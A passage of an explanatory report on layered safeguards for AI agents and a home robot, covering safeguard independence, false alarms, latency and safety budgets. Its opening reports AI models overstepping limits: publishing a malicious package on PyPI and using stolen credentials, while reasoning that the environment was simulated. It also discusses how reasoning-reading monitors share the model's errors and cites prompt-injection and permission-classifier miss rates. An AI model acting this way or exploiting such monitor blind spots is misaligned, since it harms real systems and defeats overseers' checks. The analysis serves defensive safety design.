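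Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for Python programs. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used stolen credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early on, the model had written in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it then reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model did stop when it realised its target was real, though reruns suggest this was partly luck.

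Anthropic at first judged the incidents to be more an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after a longer investigation, it revised that view and found that the models had also been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated repeat, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

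The investigators also found that the cybersecurity classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. A newer monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to the same wrong conclusion, that the environment was simulated. Such a monitor shares a source of error with the model it checks. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw each tool's output without the earlier reasoning. A monitor that reads only the actions and their results might therefore be more independent, although it would miss any warning signs in the reasoning.

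The kitchen-robot firm could make the same kind of mistake with a single "test mode" setting that turns off the protective stop and marks the room as empty in the model's input. If someone left it on after a repair, the robot would have neither a protective stop nor correct information about the toddler.

### How a designer can test for independence

The firm can start by listing everything each safeguard needs in order to work: its sensor, power supply, processor, network, base model, training data and update server, and the people who configure it. Any item on two lists could cause both safeguards to fail. Two safeguards with different names and suppliers may share a camera and a technician.

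An engineer then makes each shared item fail, or supply false information, while the robot carries cold water past a dummy. For example, the engineer can replace the camera feed with a recording of an empty hall, or use a test program to send a false speed command over the network. If one change lets the robot hit the dummy, the firm has found a single point of failure. It can give one safeguard its own source of information, or count the two safeguards as one layer when estimating risk.

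Counting the cases that both safeguards miss will reveal overlap that isn't visible on the lists. Both safeguards must judge the same dangerous cases, and each must keep running after the other has blocked the action. Suppose the firm stages 1,000 cases and each safeguard misses 100. If the safeguards failed independently, both would miss about 10 of the same cases. If both miss 40, then $b$ is about 0.36 and the pair is worth 1.4 layers. A trial of 100 cases would be too small, since independent safeguards would be expected to share only one miss, and chance could easily produce none or three.

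The count applies only to the kinds of cases in the trial. To learn about attackers, the firm needs testers to work on the assembled robot for weeks, seeing the same apologies, messages and pauses an owner would notice. The testers should record how many attempts each success took and whether they could get past the safeguards one at a time. The firm should also run the complete robot through ordinary household chores, because each layer's false alarms may not predict how often the whole system stops.

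## How to divide a fixed safety budget

A firm that has tested its safeguards together still has to decide which one to improve next. The five-person firm with the kitchen robot has little money for this. Most checks also take time, and most block some harmless actions. The firm therefore has three budgets, in euros, seconds and false alarms, and a safeguard that uses little of one can use a lot of another. A microphone that rejects ultrasound adds a little to the price of each robot but causes no delays or false alarms. A second AI model that judges every action may take an afternoon to install, but the robot's owner then has to put up with pauses and refused requests.

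### False alarms from several checks

Suppose any one of several checks can block an action, and check $i$ wrongly blocks a share $a_i$ of harmless actions, independently of the others. Together they block

$$A=1-\prod_i(1-a_i)$$

Five checks that each block 2% of harmless actions therefore block $1-0.98^5$, or 9.6%, of them together. The firm can also work backwards from the number of wrong refusals a household will accept. If a household makes 280 requests a week and will accept one wrong refusal, the whole system may block 0.36% of requests, or about 0.07% per check. The speaker-separation defence wrongly blocked about twenty times that share even in a park, one of its easier settings.

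The total share of requests blocked is smaller if the checks react to the same things. Five checks that all block the same 2% of requests block only 2% in total. With this overlap, the layers catch less harm together, but they also block fewer legitimate requests.

The firm can also change how many checks must flag an action before it is blocked. For example, if two independent checks each miss 10% of harmful actions and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones, blocking an action when either check flags it misses 1% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 4% of harmless ones. Requiring both flags raises the misses to 19% but lowers the wrongful blocks to 0.04%.

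Some coding agents require agreement of this kind. In Anthropic's automatic permission mode for Claude Code, a fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower stage reasons in writing about whether to block them. The filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by mistake, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true two-stage rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Qwen Code's permission checker also works in two stages, according to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026).

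The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. When Claude Code blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually finds another way. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In a task with 100 checked actions, a 0.4% false-alarm rate gives a one-in-three chance of at least one, which would be intolerable if each one ended the task. A robot holding a hot pan can't always retry so easily.

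### Delay in conversations and long tasks

People usually answer each other within a fraction of a second, so suppose the firm lets its safety checks add half a second to a spoken reply. Uchibeke's permission check takes about 0.05 seconds, so it fits easily. So does a guard model that produces only a short label. Two such guards took roughly 0.1 to 0.3 seconds per verdict, based on the speeds in *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

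The laboratory's own guard writes 300 to 500 tokens, mostly analysis, which takes about 5 to 10 seconds. The first token arrives in under a second, according to the paper, but the first word of an analysis isn't enough to act on. The extra time did not always help. On one benchmark, the larger version of the guard cut unsafe replies from 42% to 27%, while neither of the faster guards had any effect. On another, the larger version left 43% of replies unsafe, compared with 40% for one of the faster guards.

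The half-second limit applies only to the reply. The assistant can say "I'll order that now" and finish a slower check before placing the order. Checks can also run at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest one.

Delay matters more in long tasks, where an agent may make a hundred tool calls one after another. A guard that takes 0.2 seconds per call adds 20 seconds to such a task, and one that takes 9 seconds adds 15 minutes. *AgentDoG 1.5* avoids this delay by checking once, just before the agent's final reply, but that is too late to stop an agent from deleting a folder at call 40. The paper acknowledges this limit, and its tests include only harms that appear in the final reply, such as leaking hidden instructions.

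A better compromise is to check only irreversible calls. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without running the classifier, because version control can restore them. If 5 of the 100 calls are irreversible, even the 9-second guard adds only 45 seconds.

Reordering the checks saves much less. Azaiez and Bier (2004), in *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems*, restate a theorem about a series of independent tests that stops at the first failure. Running the tests in increasing order of $c_i/q_i$ minimizes the expected cost, where $c_i$ is the cost of a test and $q_i$ is the chance that it ends the series. For example, with cost measured in time, suppose a permission check takes 0.05 seconds, a guard takes 0.2 seconds and a scene judge takes 4 seconds, and each blocks 2% of harmless actions. The best order takes 4.1 seconds on average and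 the worst takes 4.2, because nearly every harmless action goes through all three checks.

Escalation saves far more. If only the 5% of actions flagged by the faster checks go to the scene judge, the average time falls to 0.45 seconds. The two-stage classifiers of Cunningham and colleagues save compute in the same way. The first classifier passes about 10% of traffic to a second that uses three times as much compute, so the pair uses about 43% of the compute needed to run the second on everything.

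### A formula for the remaining harm

To compare improvements, the firm can estimate how much harm gets past all the layers:

$$R=\sum_k w_k\prod_j m_{jk}$$

Here $k$ runs over the kinds of attack or accident, and $j$ over the layers. The weight $w_k$ is how often something of kind $k$ happens, multiplied by the harm it does if nothing stops it. The miss rate $m_{jk}$ is the share of cases of kind $k$ that layer $j$ lets through. If a layer has no effect on a given kind, its miss rate for that kind is 1.

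Multiplying the miss rates assumes that the layers fail independently within each kind of attack. If two layers can fail from the same cause, the firm should use the measured rate at which both miss instead of the product of their miss rates. Some purchases reduce the harm weights rather than the miss rates. For example, a backup doesn't stop an agent from deleting a folder, but it reduces the harm to a few minutes' inconvenience.

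### When one layer should get everything

Suppose there is only one kind of attack, and the misses of layer $j$ halve with every $h_j$ euros. If the firm spends $x_j$ on each layer, the remaining harm is

$$R=w\prod_j m_j(0)\,2^{-x_j/h_j}=\Big(w\prod_j m_j(0)\Big)\,2^{-\sum_j x_j/h_j}$$

where $m_j(0)$ is the miss rate before any spending. A euro spent on layer $j$ adds $1/h_j$ to the sum in the exponent, so every euro should go to the layer with the smallest $h_j$. For example, let permission misses halve with every 10,000 euros and model misses with every 20,000. If the firm has 40,000 euros and spends it all on permissions, the harm falls to a sixteenth. An even split reduces it to an eighth, and spending everything on the model reduces it to a quarter. The starting miss rates make no difference. Even if the permission rules already miss only 1% of attacks, they should get all the money.

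Few people divide a budget this way. *MORSHED* (Abdallah, Khalil and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar model, in which an attacker's chance of success falls exponentially with spending on each step of a route. In its experiment, 145 students each had 24 units of defence to place on a small network, with a cash bonus if the target survived. Only 27% of them concentrated on the single critical connection in one network, which is the best strategy under the model. Another network had a connection that was never worth defending, and 71% of the students spent some of their units on it.

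*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends an equally lopsided split for AI agents in finance, with the defender spending the whole budget on prevention and none on detection once attackers are capable enough. This result depends on the assumption that detection can make the worst losses more likely, which may not apply to a kitchen robot.

### Good reasons to spread the money

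The argument for a single layer fails if each further halving of its miss rate costs more than the one before. *Defense in Depth* (2019) prices a defence inversely to its chance of failure. In the simplest version of that rule, a layer that costs $x$ misses a share $A/x$ of attacks, so the firm must double its spending on a layer to halve its miss rate. With a budget of $10A$, one layer misses 10%. Two equal layers together miss 4%, three miss 2.7%, four miss 2.6% and five miss 3.1%. The best plan is now four layers that each miss 40%, whereas under the halving curve it was a single layer.

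Layers also cover different risks. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009), the best defense against an attacker who wants only one target is to spend the whole budget on a single perimeter. In another of its examples, a database behind a web application, the best plan splits the budget equally between two barriers. The robot resembles the second case, because no amount spent on limiting its purchases will slow its arm.

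Finally, the firm may not know whether a layer works. Suppose 50,000 euros spent on a working layer cuts misses to 10% of attacks, and 100,000 euros cuts them to 1%, but each of two layers has an even chance of being useless. The firm should expect to miss 51% of attacks if it puts 100,000 euros into one layer, but 30% if it splits the money equally between both. The benefit of splitting disappears if the same problem would make both layers useless, such as a fault in a camera they both depend on.

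The formula also leaves out the information an outer layer can provide. According to *Optimal Layered Defense For Site Protection* (2022), a paper on sensors around a guarded site, outer defences may stop less but provide information for adapting the inner ones. For example, the robot's software could lower the spending cap for a minute whenever the microphone picks up a second voice. A speaker check too unreliable to block anything could still be worth buying to trigger that lower cap.

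### A worked example with invented numbers

Consider a robot that faces spoken commands from strangers and false objects in its camera image. Every number here is invented.

| Kind of attack | Weight | Missed by the model | Missed by permissions | Missed by physical limits | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | 50 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| False camera objects | 50 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 22.5 |

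The remaining harm is 25, nearly all of it from false objects. The firm is considering three improvements.

| Improvement | Spoken commands | False camera objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 22.5 | 25 |
| Halve permission misses on spoken commands | 1.25 | 22.5 | 23.75 |
| Add a sensor check that halves missed false objects | 2.5 | 11.25 | 13.75 |
| Halve the misses of the physical limits | 1.25 | 11.25 | 12.5 |

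Better physical limits help most because they reduce harm from both spoken commands and false objects. Better permission rules help least. Permissions are the strongest layer against spoken commands, but they have no effect on false objects, which cause most of the remaining harm.

Prices can reverse that order. If the physical limits cost 30,000 euros to improve and the sensor check costs 10,000, the limits remove about 0.4 units of harm per thousand euros and the sensor check removes 1.1. A firm with 10,000 euros should buy the sensor check. With 40,000 euros it can buy both, which leaves 6.9 units of harm.

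The weights may also change, because attackers respond to defences. Azaiez and Bier model an attacker who can observe at least some of the defences and adapt. If the attackers in this example could use either method equally easily, they would all choose false objects, which succeed 45% of the time, and the total harm would be 45. Better permissions would leave it at 45, while the sensor check and the physical limits would each cut it to 22.5. In Azaiez and Bier's model, the defender tries to make the cheapest attack as expensive as possible. They caution that this approach suits some attacks poorly, such as computer attacks that cost almost nothing to attempt. Shouting through a window also costs almost nothing.

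### How large the budget should be

These calculations take the budget as given. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask how much a firm should spend in total. An attack succeeds with probability $v$, and $L$ is the loss from a success multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks, so the expected loss is $vL$. Spending $z$ lowers the probability of success to $S(z,v)$, with less effect from each additional euro. The firm chooses $z$ to minimise

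$$S(z,v)\,L+z$$

and stops when another euro would save exactly one euro of expected loss. For two families of curves, Gordon and Loeb show that the best amount never exceeds $1/e$, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

The halving curve gives the same limit. If $S=v\,e^{-az}$, the best amount is

$$z^*=\frac{\ln(avL)}{a}$$

provided that $avL$ is more than 1. As a share of the expected loss this is $\ln(y)/y$, with $y=avL$, and that expression peaks at $1/e$. Suppose the kitchen-robot firm expects to lose 100,000 euros a year, and every 10,000 euros of spending halves the loss. It should spend about 28,000. If it expects to lose only 10,000, it should spend nothing, since the first 10,000 euros would save just 5,000.

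The weakest point doesn't always need the most money. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes an imaginary manufacturer with data worth $100 million. The company should spend $4 million on protecting the data if the chance of a breach is 60%, but only $3 million if it is 80%, because the example assumes that spending reduces the risk faster when the data is more vulnerable. Similarly, if a model misses 90% of false objects and extra training barely lowers that figure, the training is a poor use of the budget.

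The 37% limit doesn't hold in general. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson (2006) constructed a case within the same framework where the best amount to spend approaches 50% of the expected loss, or 100% under slightly looser assumptions. Willemson's curves describe threats that a fixed sum can remove completely, and a microphone that doesn't respond to ultrasound comes close to doing that for ultrasonic attacks.

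A bigger difficulty for the home robot is deciding what counts as a loss. Gordon and Loeb assume a risk-neutral firm, which treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10 million euros like a certain loss of 10,000. They exclude catastrophic losses for this reason. The firm also bears only part of the harm. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of the model that adds the costs to other people. Suppose expected burns cost the firm 10,000 euros a year in claims and cost families and hospitals another 90,000. Under the halving curve, the best amount to spend is zero if the firm counts only its own losses and 28,000 euros if it counts everyone's. A safety budget based only on the firm's liability could therefore be far too small.

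### Who gets the last word

Ando (2026), in *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, discusses how to divide authority rather than money. Ando proposes that safety authority move towards the robot's own controllers as physical risk and the need for a fast reaction increase. Models in the cloud, which may take seconds or days, can propose plans but can't directly stop the robot. Computers on site approve, reject or modify those plans within milliseconds to seconds. The robot's controllers react within tens of milliseconds at most and have final authority over motion and stopping.

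Ando's rule can conflict with Gordon and Loeb's approach, in which the next euro goes wherever it saves the most, possibly to a model in the cloud. But a cheap force limiter can override the model, so the firm can treat Ando's rule as a minimum, first making sure the controllers can stop the robot whatever the model outputs and only then comparing savings per euro. This seems right for injuries, where averages are a poor guide, though Ando presents the rule as a design principle and reports no test of it.

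Under the proposal, each action awaiting approval expires after a set time, for example 500 milliseconds, so that the robot doesn't act on old information. A scene judge that takes three seconds would never approve an action in time. The firm would have to use it to check the plan beforehand and use a faster check for individual movements.

### Three agents, three orders of spending

Without reliable numbers, a builder can still rank the layers by whether anyone can undo the harm and whether outsiders can reach the input. The table applies these two criteria to a phone voice assistant, an agent that reads and operates a computer screen, and a home robot.

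| | Phone voice assistant | Screen-reading agent | Home robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that is hardest to undo | A shared location or a payment | Leaked data or deleted files | Burns and other injuries |
| Input open to outsiders | Microphone | Everything on the screen | Microphone, camera and lidar |
| Spend first on | Tool permissions | Narrow accounts and backups | Limits on speed, force and reach |
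| Then | Microphone hardware | A more resistant model | The sensors those limits rely on |
| Then | Speaker separation | Checks on irreversible actions | A check that understands the scene |
| Last | The model's training | Filters on page content | The model's training |

Unlike the other two, the phone has a touchscreen, which a stranger's voice can't operate. Its maker can let anyone within earshot set a timer but require a fingerprint before the assistant shares a location or pays someone new. Fingerprint requests have to be rare. Judging by the test of Claude Code's prompts, confirmation by someone tired of prompts has a miss rate of about 0.95, so it barely changes the remaining harm. An owner would probably do better at spotting a gift card order that nobody in the house had placed. Speaker separation can then trigger a confirmation instead of a refusal. Training the model comes last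 in the budget because a phone maker that rents its model already gets most of that training from the supplier.

For the screen-reading agent, limited logins and backups come first because they reduce the harm however the agent goes wrong. The choice of model comes next, since a rule can't predict what a click will do. Trajectory Labs tested agents with a browser on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. Without a permission checker, attacks succeeded in 19% of attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% on recent Claude models. OpenAI's automatic reviewer cut the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol to 5.8%. In this test, switching to a more resistant model helped more than adding a check to a weaker one. However, Anthropic commissioned the test, and the attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model rather than against each model tested. An attacker who prepared for the newer models would probably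 do better.

The firm should fund the home robot's physical limits first, because nobody can undo a burn and strangers can reach all of the robot's inputs. The sensors come next, since the limits fail if the distance readings are wrong. A cap on the shopping account is cheap enough to add on the first day, whatever else the firm buys. Putting the caution in the action layer, as in conservatism allocation, also reduces false alarms. Slowing the arm from 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s adds two seconds to a two-metre movement, but the robot still moves the pan for its owner. The scene check comes before further model training because the firm can build and test it without access to its supplier's model.

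### The missing numbers

Most inputs to the formula are still guesses. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often strangers try to command home robots, and too few such robots exist to give a reliable rate. Miss rates exist for some layers, but usually for the wrong conditions. Ando notes that robot benchmarks rarely focus on near misses or on whether robots reject unsafe instructions. Anthropic warns that its permission classifier's 7% miss rate comes from synthetic attacks and shouldn't be taken as the rate in real use. Yang measured how often two safeguards for software agents miss the same cases, but a robot firm would need that measurement for a model and a distance limit.

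The least known input is how quickly spending reduces misses. Willemson points out that we have no reason to assume Gordon and Loeb's curves match any real case. Anthropic has published roughly one point on such a curve. The permission classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after a two-week project in which Apollo Research attacked it and Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic didn't give the cost, and we can't tell from one point whether another two weeks would reduce misses as much.

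In the invented example, improving the permission layer would remove less harm than the sensor check would, whether the layer now misses none of the spoken commands, all of them, or any share in between, so measuring that miss rate more precisely would waste money. The weights matter more, because better permissions would remove more harm than the sensor check if spoken commands had over nine times the weight of false objects. That could well be true of deliberate attacks on a home, since shouting through a window is much easier than fooling a camera. But mirrors and television screens also create false objects without any attacker. The firm can estimate how often by logging, for a few weeks, each time its test robots' cameras detect something that the lidar doesn't.
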